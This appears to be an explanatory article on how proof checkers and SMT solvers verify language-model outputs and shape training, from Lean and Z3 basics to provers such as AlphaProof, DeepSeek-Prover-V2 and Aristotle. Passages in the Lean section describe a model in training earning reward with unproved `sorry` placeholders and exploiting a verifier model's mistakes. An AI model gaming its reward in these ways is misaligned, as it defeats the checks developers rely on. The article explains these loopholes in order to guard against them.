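# Automated proof checking in the training of language models: how neuro-symbolic methods try to make outputs verifiable

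## What does it mean for a machine to check what a language model says?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from examples, with symbolic systems, which manipulate formulas by fixed rules. In recent work the neural network is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is correct. A symbolic system cannot read English or come up with an approach to a problem, but any derivation it accepts follows from the premises. So in most neuro-symbolic systems, the model proposes an answer, a proof or a translation, and a formal tool checks it.

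Developers can run such a check on a finished model's answers. They can also run it during training, where the result determines which texts the model learns from or which of its answers earn a reward. They hope this will make the model's outputs easier to verify, first in mathematics and perhaps also in work such as reading contracts or applying a company's rules.

Two kinds of formal tool, proof checkers and SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, do most of the checking. A proof checker is a deterministic program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An SMT solver searches for values that make all the logical formulas in a set true, or shows that no such values exist.

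A small argument shows how both work. If the alarm rings, the door locks. If the door locks, the light turns red. The alarm rings. Therefore the light turns red. If A stands for "the alarm rings", B for "the door locks" and C for "the light turns red", the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and the conclusion is C. The arrow means "implies". Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same three formulas in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* to explain FoVer, their method for labelling reasoning steps.

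Neither tool could have replaced the sentences with letters and arrows. Translating ordinary language into a formal language is called formalization, or autoformalization when a model does it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried autoformalization on competition mathematics in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. One school problem was to find how many girls would be left over in rows of four if seven are left over in rows of eight. The model turned this into an assumption, n mod 8 = 7, and a claim to prove, n mod 4 = 3. This translation is faithful, which means that the formal version has the same meaning as the text. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translated 150 problems for the proof assistant Isabelle, and Wu and colleagues judged only 38 of the translations (25.3%) perfect.

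### Translate and solve

In 2023 two systems applied this division of labour to logic puzzles in English. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, the standard formal language for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". The theorem prover Prover9 then determined whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises. The model produced ten translations of each problem, and the majority verdict became the answer.

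On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles generated by a program, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, about 26 points higher than when it reasoned step by step in English. The gain came from handing the deduction to the prover, not from writing in logic. When the model wrote out the formulas but had to predict the verdict itself, it did no better than when it answered directly. On FOLIO, a set of puzzles that human experts wrote in more natural English, LINC gave no advantage. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with it and 75.3% without it, a difference well within chance. Some of the failures came from facts so obvious that they were left out of the puzzle. For example, nothing about Harry follows from a premise about what happens "when a person reads a book" until someone adds the formula that Harry is a person. An unstated assumption that a conclusion needs in order to follow logically is called a bridging premise.

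*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used several solvers for different types of puzzle and added a repair loop. If a solver could not run a translation, the model received the error message and tried again. The loop fixed little beyond grammar, because a solver can report a missing bracket but gives no error for a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. On FOLIO, the loop raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. On puzzles from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% ran before repair and 39.8% after it.

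Those percentages come from models that are now three years old. Both systems prompted their models with a few worked examples and did not train them further, so the solver's results did not change the models themselves.

### Lean: statements, proofs, tactics and the kernel

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. It has become the usual choice for training models on formal mathematics. Google DeepMind, for example, used it to build AlphaProof.

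Lean checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. In most programming languages every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer can check types mechanically. In Lean a statement is also a type, and the expressions of that type are its proofs, as the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains. For example, a proof of A → B ("A implies B") is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B.

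Here is the alarm argument in Lean, with a proof of three lines:

```lean
example (A B C : Prop) (hAB : A → B) (hBC : B → C) (hA : A) : C := by
  apply hBC
  apply hAB
  exact hA
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces three propositions, gives names to the three premises (hAB, hBC and hA), and puts the conclusion C after the last colon. That conclusion is the goal. The word "by" opens a list of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The proof runs backwards from the goal:

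- `apply hBC` uses B → C. To get C it is enough to have B, so the goal changes from C to B.
- `apply hAB` uses A → B in the same way, and the goal changes from B to A.
- `exact hA` supplies the premise A, which is exactly the goal. Nothing remains to prove.

Tanimoto (2025), in *Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean*, a lecture course at the University of Rome "Tor Vergata", gives the same proof with other letters and prints the expression the tactics produce. In the letters used here, that expression is `hBC (hAB hA)`. The function `hAB` takes the proof of A and returns a proof of B, which `hBC` then takes to return a proof of C. If the proof had started with `apply hAB` instead, Lean would have stopped with an error, because A → B yields B and the goal is C.

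Tactics can be long and clever programs, and some search for a proof on their own, but each has to end in an expression like the one above. A separate component, the kernel, checks that expression against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel is small by design. According to the Lean reference manual, its official version is in C++, and programmers have independently rewritten it in Rust and in Lean itself, so that one implementation can catch the bugs of another. In an interview with Ben Lorica, de Moura said that Lean is a big piece of code, but a person who wants to rely on a result has to trust only the kernel (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). This is why a language model is acceptable for writing proofs even if its guesses are wild, since the kernel rejects invalid ones.

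Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without proving it. Mathematicians can use it to leave a gap and come back later, and Lean issues only a warning, not an error. A training program that checked only for errors would therefore reward empty proofs. The remedy in the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs is to print the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any use of `sorry`, even in an earlier result that the theorem relies on.

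The check also depends on the top line of the example, which is a specification, a formal statement of what an output must satisfy. The kernel checks the proof against this line and has no access to the English sentences about alarms and doors. If the specification mistranslates those sentences, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

### SMT solvers and the test for entailment

Lean requires someone to supply the proof, while an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver needs only the formulas and does the searching itself. The best-known SMT solver is Microsoft's Z3, which de Moura also co-wrote. "Modulo theories" means that the formulas may involve numbers, lists and other data as well as true-or-false variables. In an example from a University of Waterloo tutorial on Z3, the solver finds a solution for x > 10 and y = x + 2, but no solution remains once the user adds y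 < 11.

Z3 gives one of three answers. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that Z3 has found values that make all the formulas true, and the user can ask to see them. The answer "unsat" means that no such values exist. On hard problems, Z3 may return "unknown".

A solver can test whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises by searching for a counterexample. Premises entail a conclusion if there is no situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. So the user gives the solver the premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion. If the solver returns "unsat", the conclusion follows. If it returns "sat", the values it found are a counterexample.

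For the alarm argument the script is short:

```
(declare-const A Bool)
(declare-const B Bool)
(declare-const C Bool)
(assert (=> A B))
(assert (=> B C))
(assert A)
(assert (not C))
(check-sat)
```

Z3 returns "unsat" because the formulas can't all be true. A must be true, so A → B makes B true and B → C makes C true, but the last formula requires C to be false.

Testing whether a formula must be true requires asserting its negation, which is easy to forget. A script from the University of Freiburg first asserts a similar chain of implications without negating it and gets "sat", which shows only that the formula can be true.

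So far the solver has checked that C follows from the premises, and that says nothing about how a model got there. Suppose a model wrote this solution:

Step 1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
Step 2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

The conclusion is right, but step 2 cites the wrong premise. It should cite B → C. Testing each step separately finds the error. For each step, the solver receives only the formulas that the step cites and the negation of the step's conclusion.

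| Check | Formulas sent to the solver | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole argument | A → B, B → C, A, not C | unsat | C follows from the premises |
| Step 1 | A → B, A, not B | unsat | The step is valid |
| Step 2 as the model wrote it | B, A → B, not C | sat | The step is invalid |
| Step 2 with the right premise | B, B → C, not C | unsat | The step is valid |

In the counterexample to the faulty step, A and B are true and C is false, so the alarm rings and the door locks, but the light stays off. Nothing cited in the step rules this out.

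Kamoi and colleagues state that, in the step test, each step may use only the given premises and earlier results. A model that wrote "from D and D → C, conclude C" would pass the solver's test even if the two formulas were neither given nor derived earlier. Catching this error requires a separate check that compares the step's citations with the premises.

Contradictory premises are another problem. If the premises alone have no solution, adding a formula cannot create one, so the solver will return "unsat" for every conclusion. It is sensible to run the premises by themselves first. The premises of the alarm argument pass this check, since A, B and C can all be true together.

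The test also covers LINC's third verdict, "uncertain". Without the premise that the alarm rings, the two implications are compatible with both C and "not C", so neither follows. Running the solver twice, once with the conclusion and once with its negation, distinguishes the three verdicts.

### Turning a check into training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make some continuations more likely and others less. A check can influence training only through a quantity that the training procedure uses. In reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training favours those that score well, that quantity is the score, called the reward.

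An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The flawed solution above would earn the full reward because it ends in the correct answer, C. A step reward depends on whether the reasoning steps pass a check, so this solution would lose some or all of the reward for citing the wrong premise. A strict rule gives no reward unless every step passes, while a graded rule would give this solution half.

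A trained model, called a verifier model, can check reasoning in place of a formal tool. If it scores each step, it is called a process reward model. Unlike a solver, it can check reasoning written in ordinary English, but it can make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them.

Three training methods come up again and again.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest training method. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make each token of those answers more probable. SFT uses no reward and no bad examples, so the result depends on which answers the developer includes.

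Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The most common version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023. Write π(w) and π(l) for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and the worse answer, and π₀(w) and π₀(l) for those that a frozen copy from before training gives them. DPO minimizes

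loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, measured against the starting point. A solver can supply the pairs: a solution in which every step passed, next to one in which a step failed.

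Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a reward, and training compares the answers within the group. The score that drives the update is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

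If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the successful answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing each answer's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the successful answer (0.75 / 0.433) and about −0.58 for each of the others (−0.25 / 0.433). Training then makes the tokens of the successful answer more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

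In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer shares the same advantage. If the flawed alarm solution is the successful answer and the reward depends only on the outcome, training reinforces the bad citation in step 2 as strongly as the valid reasoning in step 1.

A strict step reward would give that solution 0. All four rewards would then be 0, so each would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. A check that almost no answer passes is therefore of little use for training, however reliable it is.

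A graded reward doesn't fully solve the problem either. Rewards of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Training therefore reinforces a half-valid solution as strongly as a fully valid one if every other solution in its group scores 0. The half-valid solution is at a disadvantage only when the same group contains a fully valid one.

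### Where the check can sit

A developer can put a formal check in four places, and they differ in what happens to the result.

A checker can filter training data. The developer generates many solutions, discards those that fail the check and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The filter would discard the alarm solution unless it tested only the conclusion. Wu and colleagues used this method with proofs in 2022. Their prover searched for proofs of autoformalized statements, and they trained it on the proofs that Isabelle accepted.

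The solver can label steps, marking step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect. The developer keeps both, and a process reward model learns from the labels to recognize errors. Kamoi and colleagues use the example this way. The process reward model then judges reasoning in ordinary English without the solver, so its judgments do not carry the solver's guarantee.

The check can set the reward directly. The solver or Lean then runs inside the training loop and scores each answer as the model produces it. Speed matters because one training run may require millions of checks. Loopholes like `sorry` also matter, because reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward.

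Finally, a checker can screen each answer before a user sees it. The operator decides whether a failure leads to another attempt, a warning or no answer. When a translation would not run in Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM, the system fell back on the answer that the model had reached by reasoning in English, which no solver had checked. Screening doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps making the same mistakes and the operator has to check every answer.

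## How does a proof checker train a model to write formal proofs?

Formal proofs suit this kind of training because Lean can check the model's output directly, without anyone having to translate an English answer into logic. The developer supplies a statement in Lean, the model writes a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it.

One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of formal statements that have no proofs yet.
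2. Let the model write several proofs of each.
3. Run every proof through Lean, with a time limit.
4. Give a proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.
5. Update the model's weights so that proofs like the accepted ones become more probable.
6. Start again with the updated model.

Training has to treat a proof as rejected if it contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains its prover with rewards based on Lean's checks, and a proof that has a syntax error or times out receives no reward, just like one with a wrong deduction. A correct proof therefore counts as a failure if Lean takes too long to check it.

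### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning

Developers update the model in two main ways. The first, expert iteration, trains the model only on successful proofs, so failed proofs don't affect its weights. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used it in the first stage of training DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In each iteration, the current best model attempted the problems that earlier versions had failed to prove. The researchers added the proofs that Lean verified to the supervised fine-tuning dataset and trained the next model on the larger dataset.

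Reinforcement learning also uses failed proofs. With GRPO, a failed proof becomes less probable if another proof of the same statement succeeded. In their second stage, Ren and colleagues drew 256 problems per iteration and had the model write 32 proofs of each, giving Lean 8,192 proofs to check. If only one of the 32 proofs passes, its advantage is about 5.6 and that of each other proof is about −0.18, so a rare success has a strong effect on the model.

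To collect proofs quickly, DeepSeek started with expert iteration, in which the model wrote Lean code without first reasoning in English. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a slower version that reasons before it writes code.

### Why one verdict covers every step

The alarm solution with the wrong citation in step 2 would have earned an outcome reward, but it fails in Lean. If `hB` is a proof of B, the flawed step becomes `exact hAB hB`, and Lean rejects it because `hAB` takes a proof of A. A formal proof has no separate final answer that could be right while the reasoning is wrong. A reward that depends only on whether the whole proof passes therefore already requires every inference to be valid.

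The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover of that name that drafts its proofs in English before writing them in Lean. One draft for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) included the claim that once a term of a sequence is smaller than the term before it, the whole sequence becomes strictly decreasing. The draft had confused sequences that decrease at some point with sequences that always decrease. A human grader might miss this error, but Lean would not accept it, and Aristotle corrected it while formalizing the argument.

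Lean checks only the formal proof, not the English reasoning that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes first. Ren and colleagues noticed that the finished proofs often didn't follow the plan in that reasoning, so early in training they penalized proofs that left out the planned intermediate results. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

### Where millions of statements come from

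The training loop needs only formal statements, since the model supplies the proofs, but people have written too little Lean to provide enough of them. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the AlphaProof team fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from English into Lean. AlphaProof's training data came to 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 for each original problem, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press release (2025).

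Many of these translations may be wrong, but the errors do limited harm at this stage because a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement, and the model can learn from any correct proof of it. Even a false statement is useful if the model can try to refute it. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Aristotle can also use part of its search to try to prove the negation of a goal.

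A more harmful error makes a statement trivial, for example by giving it contradictory premises. Harmonic filtered out trivial proofs before training. Where its dataset included a human proof, Harmonic also used a judge model to remove formal proofs that did not correspond to the human one. Whether a statement matches the original text matters much more once somebody wants to rely on the result.

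Provers can also produce new statements. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's STP, one of the sources of DeepSeek's training data, has a model invent conjectures that are close to known theorems and within reach of the prover. Any intermediate goal that Aristotle proves during a search can become a training example, as if it had been the main theorem.

### Hard statements and sparse rewards

If a model can prove a statement in one attempt out of a thousand, a group of 32 attempts will contain a success only about 3% of the time. In the other 97% of groups, every proof scores 0 and the model learns nothing. If the success rate is one in ten, about 97% of groups contain at least one accepted proof. So most of the learning takes place on statements that the model can already prove occasionally. For reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues selected only challenging problems that the fine-tuned model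 could sometimes solve.

To make use of harder problems, they broke them up. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, first wrote a sketch of a proof with gaps in it. A sketch of the alarm argument might look like this:

```lean
example (A B C : Prop) (hAB : A → B) (hBC : B → C) (hA : A) : C := by
  have hB : B := by sorry
  exact hBC hB
```

The `have` line states a subgoal, B, and `sorry` leaves it unproved. The last line derives C from B. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to replace each `sorry` with a real proof. When it replaced them all, the result was a complete proof of a theorem that the small prover could not prove in one go.

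Ren and colleagues collected several hundred such proofs and appended each to DeepSeek-V3's English reasoning about the problem. The large model learned from these examples before reinforcement learning began. The subgoals also became training statements, once with the earlier subgoals as premises and once without. These statements gave the prover easier problems on which it could earn a reward.

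### From AlphaProof to the provers of 2026

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. It searches over possible proof steps in Lean, and each proof that Lean verifies reinforces the language model. At the 2024 IMO it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

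AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the human contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated variations and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on one problem and its variants instead of the 80 million general statements. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the paper acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

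DeepSeek-Prover-V2 followed in April 2025, with weights that anyone can download. On the test half of MiniF2F, 244 formalized problems mostly from school competitions, the version with 671 billion parameters proved 61.9% with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32, and 88.9% with 8,192. Extra attempts help because Lean can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures. On PutnamBench, which is drawn from a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, the model proved 49 of 658 problems.

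Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. People again wrote the formal statements of the problems by hand. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle searches step by step. One model, with over 200 billion parameters, both proposes tactics and estimates how promising each position is. Its training resembles expert iteration. The model learns to propose tactics only from successful proofs, but it learns to judge positions from both those proofs and nearby positions that the search disproved or could not prove after much effort.

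Aristotle runs a second loop around this search. It writes an informal proof, divides it into lemmas, formalizes them and tries to prove each one. If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle revises the list of lemmas and tries again, and it can also retrain on its failed attempts. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached gold-medal level at the same contest by writing whole proofs and revising them until Lean accepted them, so step-by-step search was evidently not essential.

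By late 2026, provers had solved every problem in PutnamBench. *h1* (2026), a paper on theorem proving, cites a January 2026 announcement by the company Logical Intelligence that its system Aleph had solved the benchmark. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems, including Aleph, that had each solved all 672 problems in the current version by August or September. Less than a year and a half earlier, the best published result had been 49 problems.

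Researchers have moved on to open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine of them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and running Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. So with a strong enough model, elaborate search mainly saved money on these problems.

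Harmonic has also made Aristotle available to mathematicians. Aristotle found and verified the first proofs of some of the results in *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a number theory paper. One of the paper's mathematicians then studied Aristotle's arguments and wrote new proofs. Formalization no longer requires a specialized prover. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier AI model can verify their own papers. OpenAI's collection of 722 mathematics papers from October 2026 included Lean code for about 45% of them, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

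### Rewarding individual tactics

A proof that fails at its last step earns the same reward of 0 as one that fails at its first. But Lean's error messages include positions, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses them to compute a step reward.

In their method the model still writes a whole proof before Lean checks it. Lean parses the proof into a tree, in which tactics appear as nodes that can carry error messages. Kim and Yun's program sorts the tactics by where they start in the text, so that they are back in the order in which the model wrote them. It then looks for the earliest tactic with an error. Take this failed attempt at the alarm argument:

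```lean
  apply hBC
  apply hBC
  exact hA
```

The first line is fine, but the second fails because B → C yields C and the goal is now B. Kim and Yun treat everything from that point on as failed, including the third line, even if Lean reports no separate error there. They call this first-error propagation. A language model writes from left to right, so whatever it writes after an error builds on an invalid beginning.

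Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05 and all the others score −0.1. These scores enter the GRPO update through a second term:

advantage of a token = outcome advantage + (tactic score − mean outcome reward of the group).

The part in parentheses applies only to the first token of each tactic. The other tokens receive only the outcome advantage. Kim and Yun chose the first token because it usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply`, and so determines what kind of step follows.

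Suppose one proof in a group of four passes, so that the outcome advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58 and the mean reward is 0.25. For the failed alarm proof, the first tokens of the three tactics receive these values:

- first `apply hBC`: −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88
- second `apply hBC`: −0.58 + (−0.1 − 0.25) = −0.93
- `exact hA`: −0.93 as well

In the accepted proof, the first token of each tactic receives 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48. In the failed proof, training discourages even the valid step, only slightly less than the faulty ones. The method makes a clearer difference when all four proofs fail. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal, but this method still has the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1, so the update most strongly discourages the steps from the first error on.

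Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters each, Dong and Ma's STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Because the DeepSeek model initially wrote poor proofs, they first fine-tuned it on 500,000 STP examples. Reinforcement learning used 10,000 examples, with four proofs per statement, and took less than a day on four graphics processors (GPUs). They evaluated the provers on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

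| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards | Gain over outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 1.4 |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 1.3 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 1.2 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
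| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 | 0.9 |

The tactic rewards helped in seven of the eight settings, but only slightly. The test sets have 244 and 186 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three or four problems, and the standard deviations are as high as one percentage point. The exception was STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts, which ended marginally below its starting score. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, the DeepSeek model scored 57.8% both with tactic rewards alone and with tactic and outcome rewards combined.

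It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from locating the error. In one variation, every tactic in a rejected proof scored −0.1, regardless of where the error was. STP-Lean still reached 57.7% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, both higher than with outcome-only training. The extra weight on the first token of each tactic may explain part of this. When Kim and Yun instead spread the tactic reward over all of a tactic's tokens, the MiniF2F score with 64 attempts fell from 59.2% to 57.8%. The error's position seems to matter more on ProofNet, where equal penalties lowered the scores from 18.6% to 17.6% and from 19.0% to 18.1%. Removing first-error propagation lowered all four of STP-Lean's scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

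Lean checks whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer to its goal. On a 2019 IMO problem about an unknown function f, the trained model wrote out the given equation for nine pairs of small numbers and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The call failed because `omega` could not handle a claim about an arbitrary function. It received the full penalty, while the earlier steps that had led the proof into a dead end received the smaller one because Lean had accepted them.

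### What the checker costs

The tactic rewards added almost no computation to training, because Lean had to run on every proof anyway. Running Lean takes considerable computation itself. If each of the 8,192 proofs in one of DeepSeek's iterations took 15 seconds to check, the whole set would take 34 hours on a single processor core, or a little over two minutes on a thousand cores.

Time limits reduce computation and also affect what the model learns. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst results, since even fairly simple proofs often took longer and earned no reward. Fifteen seconds worked best overall, and raising the limit to 30 brought no further benefit. They argue that a moderate limit steers the model towards short, standard proofs, which carry over better to new problems.

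Language models run on GPUs, but Lean runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and a machine with GPUs has too few CPUs for Lean to keep up. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes how the company moved Lean to a separate service that can grow independently of the GPUs. To save money, the company rents machines that the cloud provider may take back at any moment. Each request therefore includes a compressed copy of the proof's current state, so that any machine can continue from there. If a machine goes offline, a central router gives its unfinished work to another.

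The router also keeps one queue for the whole cluster and passes each request to the next idle processor. When the queue grows too long, a script adds machines. The script cut the time needed to expand the service a hundredfold from two hours to ten minutes. While Aristotle was working on the 2025 IMO problems, Harmonic ran Lean on nearly 500,000 CPUs at once.

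## How can a proof checker vet training data written in ordinary language?

The provers in the last section worked entirely in Lean, but most text used to train language models is in ordinary language. Before a checker can filter or label such text, someone has to match its sentences with formal statements.

Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, had a language model translate finished English solutions into Lean and used the results of Lean's checks to choose training data. In FoVer, Kamoi and colleagues avoided having to match English to formal notation by labelling steps that models had already written formally. They then tested whether a verifier model trained on those labels could find errors in reasoning written in English. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had a model write each proof step in both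 English and Lean, then labelled the English version with the result of Lean's check.

### Translating English solutions into Lean

Leang and colleagues first used GPT-4o to write new questions. They showed it solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, and asked for questions that such solutions could answer. Two versions of GPT-4o then solved each new question step by step in English. The new questions have no answer key, so a developer can't filter the solutions by checking their final answers against one.

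The question goes through a check of its own before the solutions do:

1. A language model rewrites the question in symbols.
2. GPT-4o turns the symbols into Lean code, and Lean checks the code.
3. GPT-4o translates the code back into English (back-translation).
4. GPT-4o compares the result with the original question, and the pipeline drops the question if they don't match.

Lean is used only in the second step. GPT-4o judges whether the code means the same as the question, and since it also wrote the translation, it may repeat its own misreading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses different models for these jobs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro translating back and GPT-5.5 judging, and combines back-translation with other checks. On 1,810 pairs of texts and formalizations, this combination accepted wrong formalizations at a lower rate than the other methods tested.

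In a sample of 2,000 questions, 30% failed at this stage. In a separate breakdown, 23.1% failed, 13.1% in translation and 10% in the comparison. Leang and colleagues suggest that these questions were unclear, but some may have been clear questions that GPT-4o translated badly. Some bad questions also passed. In one, an art collector buys an unknown number of paintings, which the model calculated as 15.56. The model had made an algebra mistake, but the correct algebra gives about 3.1, which is not a whole number either.

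If the question passes, GPT-4o translates each step of the solution into Lean. The outcome is "verified" if every step passes, "false" if Lean refutes a step, and "error" if the code doesn't run. After an error, GPT-4o receives its code and Lean's error message and tries again, up to five times, a process Leang and colleagues call iterative autoformalization. This raised the share of runnable translations from 60% to 87%. Most successful repairs took at most three rounds, and solutions that needed more often still failed after seven.

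Repair matters for training because a filter that allowed only one attempt would favour easy problems. The average length rose from 731 tokens in the first round to 1,343 in the fifth, so the later rounds probably kept some of the more complicated solutions in the data.

As with the repair loop in Logic-LM, the 87% shows that the code ran, but not that the translations were faithful. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking the meaning "a genuinely different and harder problem" than checking the syntax.

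### One pair of answers, from question to training data

In one of the invented questions, Thomas buys a commercial property for $150,000. Five years later he spends $35,000 on renovations and sells it, paying a 6% commission on the selling price. He makes a profit of $120,000 after all expenses. What was the selling price?

One version of GPT-4o let S be the price and wrote S − 150,000 − 35,000 − 0.06S = 120,000. This gives S = 305,000 / 0.94, or about $324,468.09.

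The first Lean translation failed because it defined the price as 324,468.09, a rounded number. At that price the profit is slightly more than $120,000, so Lean could not prove that it was exactly $120,000. The second translation used an exact fraction but left one proof unfinished. The third defined the price by the formula that solves the equation, and Lean accepted all its proofs.

Another line of the code compared the price with an expected value and printed "verified" or "false". In the first translation both values were 324,468.09, so it printed "verified" even though the proofs above it had failed. The error messages from those proofs triggered a repair. In the final version Lean confirmed the algebra, but GPT-4o had decided which equation fitted the story, and the formal version of the question already contained the formula for the selling price.

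The other version of GPT-4o answered $414,000. It had counted the property's increased market value, instead of what Thomas paid for it, as a cost, and the check returned "false".

If both answers pass, the pipeline uses both for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If one passes and the other is false, as happened here, they become a pair for preference training with DPO. If both are false, the pipeline discards them. The finished dataset had 2,562 answers for SFT and 473 pairs for DPO, or 3,508 answers in all.

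Later projects have built similar pipelines. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) kept 14,117 of 84,641 reasoning chains from the model DeepSeek-R1 after translating them, running the code and removing duplicates. *JURY-RL* (2026) also translates, checks the translation for consistency and looks for a proof, but does so within reinforcement learning.

### How often the verdict was right

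A graduate in mathematics and statistics solved 54 of the problems by hand to check the verdicts. Lean with GPT-4o's translations was right in 46 cases, while OpenAI's o1-mini, which judged the same solutions without Lean, was right in 35. There were many wrong answers to filter out, since GPT-4o itself answered only 51.85% of the annotated questions correctly, compared with 94.46% on GSM8K.

The published table lists five of the eight mistakes as wrong solutions that passed and three as correct solutions that failed. But the table implies different numbers of correct solutions for the two judges, although both judged the same 54 solutions. Its rows and columns may be swapped, in which case three wrong solutions passed and five correct ones failed.

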